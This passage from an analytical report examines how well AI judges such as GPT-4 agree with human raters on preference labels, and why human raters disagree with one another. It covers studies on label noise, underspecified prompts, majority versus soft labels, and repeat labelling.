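With one wrong answer instead of three, the 3 drops out and the formula becomes the usual one for pairs. On this assumption, 89.8 percent on four answers corresponds to about 96 percent on pairs, and 74.9 percent to about 90 percent.

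Both models did worse on precise instructions, such as a request to answer without using the letter "u". Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.9 percent and Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9 percent, equivalent to about 83 and 68 percent on pairs. A short program can check most such instructions perfectly, and Malik and colleagues used programs to label these answers.

Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters, had the highest average over all subjects, 84.1 percent. On mathematics it scored 77.6 percent, 12 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. So a small model trained on preference labels can be a better judge overall than a much larger general model, but a worse judge of mathematics.

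Some of the benchmark's labels are more objective than others. The researchers checked every mathematics example by hand, because they considered even the best models unreliable for checking mathematics. For factual accuracy, they kept an example only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on the label, and checked a sample. This filter removed about 30 percent of the examples, possibly including many of the hardest. If both models made the same factual error, the benchmark's label may also be wrong.

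By 2026 the best judges were close to perfect on some tests. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports accuracies from 94.8 percent to 100 percent (GPT-5.5) for six recent models with its basic prompt, on about 250 judgments. The prompt still mattered, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 99.6 percent with the basic prompt (one mistake) to 82.3 percent with a longer one (44 mistakes).

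Recent AI judges also agree fairly well with experts on law, which is harder to check than arithmetic. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), AI judges used a list of criteria to mark research by AI agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa with the legal experts was 0.726 and GPT-5.4's was 0.715. GPT-5.4's kappa fell only to 0.705 when the researchers left out four questions on which nearly all the marks were the same, so those questions hadn't inflated it much.

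The researchers chose GPT-5.4 anyway because its mistakes were more balanced, a difference in bias that kappa alone doesn't reveal. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed about 1.3 items for every item it wrongly passed, while the Claude and Gemini judges wrongly failed more than three.

All the judges in the legal study agreed least with the experts on work by models from their own provider, which resembles the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But *RankJudge* (2026), a test with generated conversations, found the opposite. When GPT-5.5 wrote the pairs, it ranked second among the judges and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh. The results may differ because a model recognises differences it created on purpose more easily than mistakes it made by accident. In both cases, a test built with one model's answers can misrepresent that model's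 ability as a judge.

### Do people catch errors better?

There is some evidence against Hugging Face's suggestion that people are better at noticing inaccuracies. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the preferences of Chatbot Arena visitors with those of 32 language models, using 5,240 conversations in which a visitor had preferred one of two answers. The researchers compared the answers on 29 properties. They measured length by counting words, and GPT-4-Turbo assessed the other properties, including friendliness and the number of minor, moderate and severe errors.

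Li and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how much each property affected the choice. For each property, they report the probability that a judge prefers the answer that does better on it when the two answers are otherwise equal. A probability of 50 percent means the property makes no difference.

| Answer with fewer errors of this kind | Arena visitors | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |
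| Moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |

The visitors were almost indifferent to minor and moderate errors. Severe errors did affect their preferences, but the effect on GPT-4-Turbo's preferences was about twice as large on the regression's log-odds scale. Visitors also tended to prefer answers that supported their opinions, and disliked answers that included statements of the model's limits.

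The comparison is biased towards GPT-4-Turbo, because GPT-4-Turbo decided what counted as an error. If it missed a mistake when rating the answers, it would probably also miss it when choosing between them, and the mistake wouldn't count against it. A visitor who noticed the mistake would seem to have rejected a good answer. The researchers also left out of the error analysis any answer that GPT-4-Turbo marked as one it couldn't check reliably. This may have removed many of the cases where a person with specialist knowledge would have done better.

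Four of the researchers checked a sample of the annotations. They agreed with 85 percent of the errors GPT-4-Turbo had listed, and found that it had missed no errors in 90 percent of the answers. The annotations were therefore reasonably good, but a 13-point gap on severe errors could still be partly due to annotation mistakes.

Even if the gap is real, it measures how much errors influence people's choices, not how well people detect errors. A visitor may see a mistake and still prefer that answer because it is more useful in other ways. Many visitors probably also asked about things they didn't know and had no quick way to check the reply.

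People did better in LLMBar, where experts agreed with each other on 94 percent of labels and GPT-4 with its best prompt was right on 82.8 percent of the misleading pairs. The experts judged whether an answer followed its instruction, which a careful reader can usually tell from the text alone. The evidence from 2023 and 2024 is consistent with careful experts catching more errors than GPT-4 and casual users catching fewer. It doesn't show where paid annotators like Scale AI's fall between careful experts and casual users.

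## Why do human raters disagree with one another?

GPT-4's labels are judged against human labels, but human raters also disagree with each other. In the MT-Bench study, they disagreed on about one pair of answers in five, even with ties excluded. If the disagreements are careless mistakes, a developer can remove most of them by collecting more labels, but if raters want different things from an answer, the developer will only learn more accurately how they are split.

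### What divides raters

In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The public versions had only one combined label per pair, but the datasets' creators let the researchers use and release the individual labels.

MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs with four labels each. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four come from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. The raters chose an answer or a tie, and said whether any preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five raters who scored every answer separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues worked out the preferences from these scores, counting a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant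 one.

The researchers called a pair "diverging" if the raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs were diverging, compared with 24 percent in HelpSteer2. In 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other.

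Zhang and colleagues also report a weighted version of kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

κ = 1 − D / D_chance

D is the average squared distance between two raters' labels, and D_chance is the average expected if the labels were unrelated. On a five-step scale from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better", the squared distance is 1 for labels one step apart and 16 for labels at opposite ends. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so D was 73 percent of D_chance for MultiPref and 61 percent for HelpSteer2.

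To find the causes, the researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them into ten categories:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
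| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because the model lacks an ability | 4% | 4% |

The shares add up to about 160 percent because raters can disagree about one pair for several reasons. The reasons also depend on the prompts. Refusals and safety matter more in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

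When a prompt is underspecified, raters can choose different answers without making a mistake, because more than one reading is reasonable. In one MultiPref pair, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. In a HelpSteer2 prompt, the user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the server in the first person, while the other imitates its command line and waits for input.

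Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than rater error. But the taxonomy has no category for a rater who misread an answer or clicked carelessly. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the answers, which one rater may miss or consider less serious than another does. If a careless click had caused the disagreement over the necklaces, the researchers would probably still have attributed it to length.

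The researchers also looked for causes only in diverging pairs. If 40 percent of the pairs on which raters agreed had similar differences in length, length would explain little of the disagreement. The samples were small too. The researchers developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, and three of them then categorised 50 more from each. The margin of error on a share of 38 percent is about 10 points with 100 pairs and about 13 with 50. The three researchers' kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2.

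The frequency of diverging pairs doesn't rule out noise either. If four raters each picked the wrong answer at random one time in ten, at least one would dissent on 34 percent of pairs. The study shows that people often have good reasons to disagree about these answers, but not how often raters chose their labels for those reasons.

### How many labels are mistakes?

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeh, Tao and colleagues looked for unreliable labels in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. For each pair of answers, they counted how many of eight reward models gave the higher score to the answer the human rater had chosen.

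| Reward models that agreed with the human label | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

On just over 25 percent of pairs, at most three of the eight models agreed with the human. Yeh and colleagues take this as a sign of "a high degree of unreliability" in the human labels.

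The committee can't settle whether GPT-4 or a human rater is right when they disagree, partly because its reward models may have been trained on GPT-4's labels. The researchers chose models with high scores on RewardBench, and they name UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, as typical training data for such models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, point out that GPT-4 was also used to determine the correct answers to some of RewardBench's harder chat prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. If the committee's models were trained on the same data, they may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among all eight is weaker evidence than eight independent judgments would be.

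On the 18.7 percent of pairs where one to three models sided with the human, the models also disagreed with each other. This could mean that these pairs divide judges in general, rather than that the human made a mistake. The models also could not report that both answers were bad. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the models' choices may differ from real human preferences.

Their follow-up with human annotators suggests that far fewer than 25 percent of the labels are plain mistakes. Three annotators re-labelled 160 pairs, 40 from each row of the table. They could mark both answers as good or both as bad, and they explained each choice. The researchers then looked at the pairs where all eight models and most of the annotators disagreed with the original label, and judged that label a clear mistake in 64 percent of them. In one pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. One answer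 suggested a bed and toys, the other suggested asking the dog, and the original rater had chosen the second.

The 64 percent applies only to part of the group where no model agreed with the human, which is 7.1 percent of the dataset. Clear mistakes in that group therefore make up at most about 4.6 percent of all labels, though the other groups may also contain some.

When the three annotators disagreed, the researchers attributed 94 percent of cases to subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds, and only 2 percent to mistakes in the original labels. For example, two annotators might agree that both answers are weak, but only one might think that one answer's better wording is enough to make it preferable. This supports Zhang and colleagues' account, although annotators who have to explain themselves are probably more careful than most paid raters.

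Some random labels come from the design of the task. The annotators marked both answers as bad in many of the harmlessness pairs, often because both gave harmful advice. The original raters could not mark both as bad, so they had to choose one. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding that option.

Other developers remove disagreement from the data before training. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five people compare each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. They kept the three closest labels and dropped the pair if those labels spanned more than two points. For example, if four people answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three labels would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be dropped. They also dropped pairs whose average label rounded to zero.

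Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the third. But removing disagreements raises kappa regardless of their cause. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which uses a similar filter, attributes a wide spread in ratings either to a task that was too subjective or to raters missing something important, and the filter removes both kinds of pair.

### Preferences that are not settled

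Even a careful rater may have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels used in RLHF are like answers to survey questions on which people have no real opinion. Some raters answer only because the task requires it, while others form a preference on the spot, based on whatever stands out at the time. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and are more worried about questions of values.

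Some of their evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chat replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the same person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

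The researchers judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one like a genuine but wavering view. The researchers inferred these explanations from the content of the replies, without asking the raters. They also chose the cases for their inconsistency, so the counts don't show how common inconsistency is.

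For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from this dataset flipped the majority classification, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6 percent of prompts.

That figure seems too high for what it describes. The researchers split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew five raters at a time and took their majority label. According to their appendix, 17 of the 150 labels (11 percent) flipped when they removed the less consistent half, and 11 labels flipped when they removed the more consistent half. The published figure appears to combine the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 percent.

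The definition of inconsistency is also questionable. These raters never rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured how much each person's ratings varied among prompts about the same type of harm, compared with random groups of that person's ratings. A rater who gives a mild prompt 20 and a severe one 90 can count as inconsistent for telling them apart. Li, Mire and colleagues also deliberately over-sampled borderline cases, drawing 64 percent of the prompts from the middle three of 11 levels of harm, so majority labels on ordinary preference pairs would probably flip less often.

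The more consistent half also rated the prompts 13 points more harmful on average. If inconsistency were only random error, the two halves should have had similar averages. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore argue that more labels would not fix the problem, though their definition of inconsistency may have contributed to the gap.

Li, Mire and colleagues interpret the disagreement in these ratings as a difference in values. They tested whether raters' backgrounds and psychological traits predicted their ratings, and found that people who had experienced more online toxicity tended to rate higher. But traits explained only 2.3 percent of the variation, or 6.9 percent when the analysis included interactions between them. Much of the variation is between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain. The rest of the disagreement could come from unmeasured values or from unstable answers.

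### The case for and against a majority label

If raters disagree because some of them make mistakes, a majority label is more accurate than one person's label. When the vote is split, the developer should collect more votes on the pair or leave it out. This approach is right when a question has a correct answer that most raters can recognise. In that case, a mismatch between GPT-4 and the majority is also more likely to be GPT-4's mistake.

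If raters disagree because they want different things, the majority label records only the preference that most of them share. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a short answer and 40 percent a long one. The majority of three raters will choose the long answer 35 percent of the time. With enough raters, the majority will nearly always choose the short answer, but the label will then omit what 40 percent of people want. If GPT-4 picks the long answer, it agrees with the minority, which is not an error. A soft label of 0.6 for the short answer would preserve the split.

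Researchers have also made this argument outside chat. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" instead of "disagreement", because disagreement implies that two views can't both hold. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that a prompt can have several acceptable answers, and cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) attributes experts' disagreements about the safety of AI responses to different clinical philosophies. Averaging those ratings could produce a standard that none of the experts would defend.

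Keeping every label doesn't solve the problem on its own. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on either the majority labels or all the individual labels, then tested them against individual raters' choices. On MultiPref, the majority-label model was right 66.3 percent of the time and the all-label model 64.8 percent. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 68.3 and 67.8 percent. None of the four models could distinguish diverging pairs from pairs on which raters agreed. They scored between 0.43 and 0.49 on that test, where guessing would score 0.5.

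A Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it can't distinguish a pair of answers that divides raters from a pair that is close in quality. Zhang and colleagues did better, reaching 0.58 to 0.65, with models that predict a spread of scores for each answer. The best design for MultiPref predicted preferences as accurately as the model trained on majority labels.

Replacing the raters with a judge model also hides their disagreement. With a widely used judging prompt, a judge picked a winner on 74 percent of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 73 percent of the pairs where raters agreed. It picked one on only 43 percent of the pairs that most raters had called a tie. The judge therefore recognised many ties, but its verdicts did not distinguish the pairs that divided raters from those where they agreed.

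When a prompt was underspecified, the judge also gave higher scores to answers that covered several readings (8.5 out of 10 on average) than to answers that asked the user to clarify (6.9). These labels would hinder a developer who wants a model to ask clarifying questions.

A single round of votes often can't show whether a majority label is appropriate. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, argues against majority labels but concedes that, with three raters per post, a 2–1 split could come from one person misreading the post. The same is true of preference pairs. If 60 percent of people always prefer answer A and the rest always prefer B, three raters will split 2–1 on 72 percent of such pairs. They will split just as often if everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake 40 percent of the time.

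### What a second label from the same person could show

Asking the same people again would distinguish these two cases. Raters with fixed preferences would give the same label every time, while raters who pick B by mistake 40 percent of the time would repeat their label only 52 percent of the time. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes this check because comparing people with themselves removes differences between people.

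*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how consistently people repeat their own judgments. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. Some of the changes may have been from a preference to a tie rather than to the other answer.

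People who often change their own answers will disagree with each other even when they have the same tastes. Suppose each person has a usual preference and departs from it at random. A self-agreement rate of 68 percent then means each label matches the person's usual preference 80 percent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with the same usual preference would also agree 68 percent of the time.

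A developer could use this to estimate how often people really differ. If s is the rate at which people agree with themselves and b is the rate at which two people agree with each other, the share of pairs on which two people have the same usual preference is

m = (b + s − 1) / (2s − 1)

Two AlpacaFarm crowdworkers agree on an estimated 62 percent of pairs (b). If each would repeat their own choice 68 percent of the time (s), their underlying preferences would match on 83 percent of pairs (m), so they would really differ on about one pair in six. If s were 90 percent, m would be 65 percent and they would differ on about one pair in three. Nobody measured s for these crowdworkers, so either could be true. The formula also assumes that people are equally unstable on every pair, which is unlikely if slight preferences change more often than strong ones.

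In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, rather than which one they preferred. Their ratings were highly stable when they saw the same pair again after a long delay and in the opposite order. Yet agreement between different people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.37 for overall similarity. Carelessness can't easily explain both results, so the raters probably had different ideas of what makes two answers similar.

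Having raters label the same items again doesn't reveal every problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could give stable labels while answering different questions, and the developer would need to interview them or rewrite the instructions. A rater who always picks the longer answer would also look reliable. And raters may remember their first choice, which would make them seem more consistent than they are.

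Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. The cost is modest: in their example, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats are too few to measure one person's self-agreement precisely, because a rate of 70 percent would have a margin of error of about 20 points. Pooling 100 raters would reduce the margin to about 2 points, which is precise enough to estimate how much of the disagreement between people comes from unstable answers.

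## Does low agreement show that a prompt is hard?

A prompt is hard if raters struggle to judge its answers correctly even when one is much better than the other. Labellers can agree less often on one set of prompts than on another even when both sets are equally hard. If two labellers agree on 80 percent of pairs from everyday chat but only 70 percent of pairs from a set of reasoning questions, the reasoning prompts may be harder, but the lower agreement doesn't prove it. A hard prompt can also produce high agreement if all the labellers make the same error.

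### What else could lower the rate

If all pairs are alike and labellers make mistakes independently, a fall in agreement from 80 to 70 percent means that each labeller's accuracy has fallen from about 89 to 82 percent. Harder prompts could cause this, and so could answers that are closer in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these accuracies correspond to gaps of 2.06 and 1.49 between the two answers' scores. A developer who switches from comparing different models to comparing two answers from the same model could easily shrink the gap by that much without changing the prompts or the raters.

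Underspecified prompts also lower agreement, because raters interpret the request differently. Adding a sentence about what the user wants should raise agreement, but hiring experts should make little difference.

Careless raters affect the two kinds of agreement differently. Suppose careful raters agree with each other on 80 percent of pairs, and with GPT-4 on 80 percent as well. If every rater clicks at random on a share c of pairs, two raters will agree on this share of pairs:

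0.5 + 0.3(1 − c)²

GPT-4 doesn't click at random, so if a rater does so on a share c of pairs, the two agree at a rate of 0.5 + 0.3(1 − c). If c is 18 percent, GPT-4 and a rater agree on about 75 percent of pairs, while two raters agree on 70 percent.

Bias in GPT-4 has the opposite effect. Two people still agree on 80 percent of pairs, but GPT-4 agrees with them less often. If it agrees with them on 70 percent, its implied accuracy is about 76 percent, compared with 89 percent for a person. A lack of skill, such as GPT-4's trouble with marking mathematics, would produce the same pattern.

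| Cause | Two people | GPT-4 and a person | What should raise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | Falls | Falls | Expert raters, or a correct reference solution |
| Close pairs | Falls | Falls | Replacing one answer with a clearly worse one |
| Underspecified prompts | Falls | Falls | Saying in the prompt what the user wants |
| Careless raters | Falls | Falls about half as much | More careful raters |
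| Bias or weakness in GPT-4 | Stays the same | Falls | A different judge model |

Comparing the two rates can therefore point to careless raters or to a problem with GPT-4. It can't distinguish hard prompts from close pairs or underspecified prompts, because all three lower both rates.

### Why an average can't decide, and four votes can help

An average agreement rate also doesn't show whether the disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated in some of the pairs. For example, two invented datasets with independent votes can both have an average agreement rate of about 70 percent. In case A, every labeller is right 81.6 percent of the time on every pair. In case B, two labellers agree 90 percent of the time on half of the pairs and choose at random on the other half.

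Let p be the chance that a labeller picks the better answer in a given pair, and let x = p(1 − p). Two votes agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2x

In case A, x is 0.816 × 0.184, or 0.15, so agreement is 70 percent. In case B, x is 0.05 for the easier pairs and 0.25 for the coin flips. The average is also 0.15, so agreement is again 70 percent.

A third vote doesn't help. Three votes are unanimous with probability

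p³ + (1 − p)³ = 1 − 3x

The share of pairs on which three votes are unanimous also depends only on the average of x, so it is 55 percent in both cases. A developer with three labels per pair could not tell A from B, even with a million pairs.

With four votes, the chance of a 2–2 split is

6p²(1 − p)² = 6x²

Because x is squared, pairs with a large x now count for more. In case A, the share of 2–2 splits is 6 × 0.15², or 13.5 percent. In case B, it is 6 × 0.05², or 1.5 percent, for the easier pairs and 6 × 0.25², or 37.5 percent, for the coin flips. The average for case B is 19.5 percent.

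| Four votes on a pair | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 44.5% | 46.5% |
| 3–1 | 42.0% | 34.0% |
| 2–2 | 13.5% | 19.5% |

The difference is small enough that sample size matters. The margin of error on 13.5 percent is about 7 points with 100 pairs, which is too wide, and 3 points with 500. Labelling 500 pairs would take 2,000 labels, or about $600 at the rate Dubois and colleagues paid their crowdworkers.

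The developer also has to fix the number of votes in advance. For *PrivacyAlign*, a dataset about AI agents that leak private information, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) sought extra votes when raters disagreed without a clear majority. This is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but the pairs with the most votes are then mainly the contested ones. Counting 2–2 splits among them would make the disagreement look more concentrated than it was.

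Extra 2–2 splits would show that some pairs divide raters much more than others. That would suggest carelessness isn't the only cause, since careless raters should click at random about equally often on every pair. But the coin-flip pairs in case B could still have closely matched responses, an underspecified prompt or a hard prompt.

### Does a bigger gap bring more agreement?

The best evidence that agreement is lower when two answers are close in quality comes from MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with human raters, excluding ties, rose from 70 to nearly 100 percent as the gap in performance between the models widened. All the models answered the same 80 questions, so harder questions can't easily explain the 70 percent.

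GPT-4's consistency follows the same pattern. When it compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 in both orders, it gave the same verdict 67.5 percent of the time. The rate was 73.8 percent when it compared GPT-3.5 with the weaker Vicuna-13B, and 98.8 percent when it compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B.

Agreement was nearly perfect when one model was much better than the other, which also limits how many of the questions can have been hard. If raters had to guess on a quarter of the questions, however far apart the answers were, agreement could not have exceeded 87.5 percent for any pair of models. But the option to skip questions and the reference solutions reduced the difficulty, and leaving out ties may have removed more of the hard cases.

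When one model is much stronger than the other, high agreement also doesn't show that GPT-4 judged each answer well. If GPT-4 and the raters each preferred the stronger model on 95 percent of questions, they would agree on at least 90 percent, even if they never preferred the weaker model on the same question. They could agree this often by recognising which model generally writes better.

Comparing agreement across subjects is less informative, because the gap in quality between the answers also changes with the subject. In the humanities, GPT-3.5 won 54 percent of its MT-Bench comparisons on average and Vicuna-13B won 48 percent. In mathematics, they won 64 and 18 percent. A difference in agreement between mathematics and the humanities could therefore come from the gap between the models, the difficulty of the questions, or both.

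Hard prompts can also produce pairs of answers that are close in quality. Zheng and colleagues note that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had similar win rates in mathematics and coding because both failed some hard questions. If a prompt is hard to answer but its answers are easy to check, a rater may see that both answers are wrong and still have little reason to prefer either.

A study of persuasive writing in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the MT-Bench result. The researchers had an AI system write 5,000 arguments for a ban on single-use plastics. GPT-5-mini compared the arguments in 50,000 pairings, and the researchers turned the results into Bradley-Terry scores. They picked 50 pairs with small, medium or large gaps in score, and 288 people each judged ten of them. Participants had to choose the more persuasive argument, with no option for a tie.

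| Gap in GPT-5-mini's scores | Pairs | GPT-5-mini and the human majority | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 17 | 70.6% | 58.4% |
| 1 to 2 | 17 | 70.6% | 51.5% |
| 2 or more | 16 | 75.0% | 58.3% |

GPT-5-mini matched the majority on 12 pairs in every row, so the rate rises to 75 percent only because the last group has one fewer pair. With so few pairs, each rate has a margin of error of more than 20 points, so a real increase of 10 or 15 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

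The larger problem is that the researchers measured the gap with GPT-5-mini's own scores. A gap of 2 means GPT-5-mini should choose the higher-scoring argument about 88 percent of the time. Two people agreed on only 58 percent of such pairs, so many of the differences that affected GPT-5-mini's scores apparently mattered little to readers, or mattered in different ways to different readers. We can't tell from this result what happens when the gap is large by human standards.

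Each participant also saw two attention checks, pairs in which the researchers had set a top-ranked argument against a deliberately degraded one. Of the 310 people recruited, 292 chose correctly both times, so raters could agree about arguments on this topic when one was plainly worse. Carelessness can't explain much of the disagreement on the other 50 pairs. Someone clicking at random would pass both checks a quarter of the time, so if all 18 people who failed were clicking at random, only about six other random clickers would have passed. The low agreement probably comes from arguments that were close in quality or from differences in taste.

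### Correction or persuasion?

Zheng and colleagues instead went back to MT-Bench raters who had disagreed with GPT-4 and showed them GPT-4's argument for its verdict. The raters called the argument reasonable 75 percent of the time and were willing to change their vote 34 percent of the time.

If all of these changes were corrections, careless or hurried raters caused about a third of the disagreements. GPT-4 and the raters disagreed on 34 percent of the opening questions when ties are included, so the changes would affect about 12 percent of all comparisons. If the published rate uses the original votes and the raters always switched to GPT-4's verdict, agreement would rise from 66 to about 78 percent.

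Some of the changes were probably corrections. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which a user asked for headlines about bio-energy that handled the ethical dilemmas carefully. According to GPT-4's explanation, one assistant's headlines ignored the ethics. A rater who had missed this could check it in a few seconds. The raters didn't simply defer to GPT-4, since they kept their vote in two-thirds of cases.

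But GPT-4 could also argue fluently for either answer, as it did with the lists of Japanese business etiquette. A rater who saw only one of these arguments might change a good vote, especially when the answers are close in quality.

The study had no control group that could separate correction from persuasion. The researchers could have shown raters who agreed with GPT-4 an equally fluent explanation for the opposite verdict. If about a third of those raters had also been willing to change their verdict, the 34 percent would mostly reflect persuasion, but if only one in twenty had, most of the changes would look like corrections.

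We also can't learn much about hard prompts from the raters' answers. In 41 percent of cases, raters found GPT-4's judgment reasonable but kept their own vote, which suggests that the two answers were close in quality or that tastes differed. The rater could also have been unable to tell which answer was right, but the voting page had no option to report this.

Tamber and colleagues used a design that lowers the risk that the AI persuades raters. Raters first recorded a preference and wrote down their reason. They then saw an AI-generated comparison that listed the information in each response without judging either, and could revise their label. A rater who changes their label is more likely to have noticed a fact they missed than to have given in to an argument. The comparison could still mislead raters by leaving something out.

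Two raters in this dataset agreed on 78.1 percent of preferences. The researchers had kept only pairs in which most of their AI judges favoured the same response, which probably removed many of the closest pairs. Some of the remaining disagreement may reflect different views about privacy, which the dataset was meant to record.

### When people agree with each other but not with the model

If prompts are hard for everyone, people should disagree with each other about as much as they disagree with the model. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) appears to show this pattern. A Llama 3.3 70B judge and human experts sorted chatbots' replies to users who had challenged an answer, according to whether the chatbot maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. The judge agreed with one expert on 70.9 percent of 320 replies (kappa 0.52), and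 two experts agreed with each other on 69.0 percent of a subset of 100 (kappa 0.54).

The researchers concluded that much of the difficulty came from the fine distinctions between categories. When they merged the four categories into two, based on whether the chatbot had kept or dropped its claim, kappa rose to 0.67, both between the judge and an expert and between the two experts.

Another of their results complicates this explanation. On replies where the two experts had agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9 percent of the time. If the same replies had been difficult for the judge and the experts, the judge should have done better than usual on these. With two categories, it matched them 85.2 percent of the time. The judge therefore seems to have separated neighbouring categories, such as "maintained" and "modified", differently from both experts. So agreement rates can be similar even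 when the model differs systematically from people.

The two headline rates also come from samples that differed in difficulty for the judge. It matched the experts on about 31 of the 69 replies on which they agreed. Even if it had matched the first expert on all of the other 31 replies, its agreement on the subset would have been about 62 percent, well below 70.9 percent.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a clearer case of a weak judge. Nine people scored 300 answers by a small GPT-2 model from 0 to 100, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. This is unusually high, though it would be easier to reach if some answers were clearly good and others very bad. The correlation with the average human score was only 0.275 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B. Both models scored the answers too high, LLaMA by 23 points on average and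 Qwen by 10.

The human raters agreed readily on these answers, so hard prompts can't explain why the models disagreed with the raters. Repeating the question wouldn't have exposed the problem, because LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score three times in a row for 97.3 percent of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3 percent. These figures don't carry over to GPT-4, because the models are small and the study used scores, not preference pairs.

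Stronger judges can also differ widely on the same items. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares three judges with the majority preference of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority 75.3 percent of the time and Gemini-2.5-Pro 73.9 percent, but Claude-4-Sonnet agreed only 50.0 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.08. A developer using only Claude-4-Sonnet might have concluded that the samples were nearly impossible to judge.

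People and models may also disagree because they value different things. *DSArena* (2026) covers 500 comparisons of reports written by AI data-science agents, each judged by people and by three language models. People chose the report with more pages 68.9 percent of the time, compared with an average of 57.6 percent for the models. The models were more likely than people to choose the agent that had made more tool calls (67.9 against 60.6 percent) or produced more files (71.7 against 64.9 percent). Some of the disagreement was therefore systematic, which difficulty alone wouldn't explain. The figures don't show whose choices were better, because these features may go along with quality.

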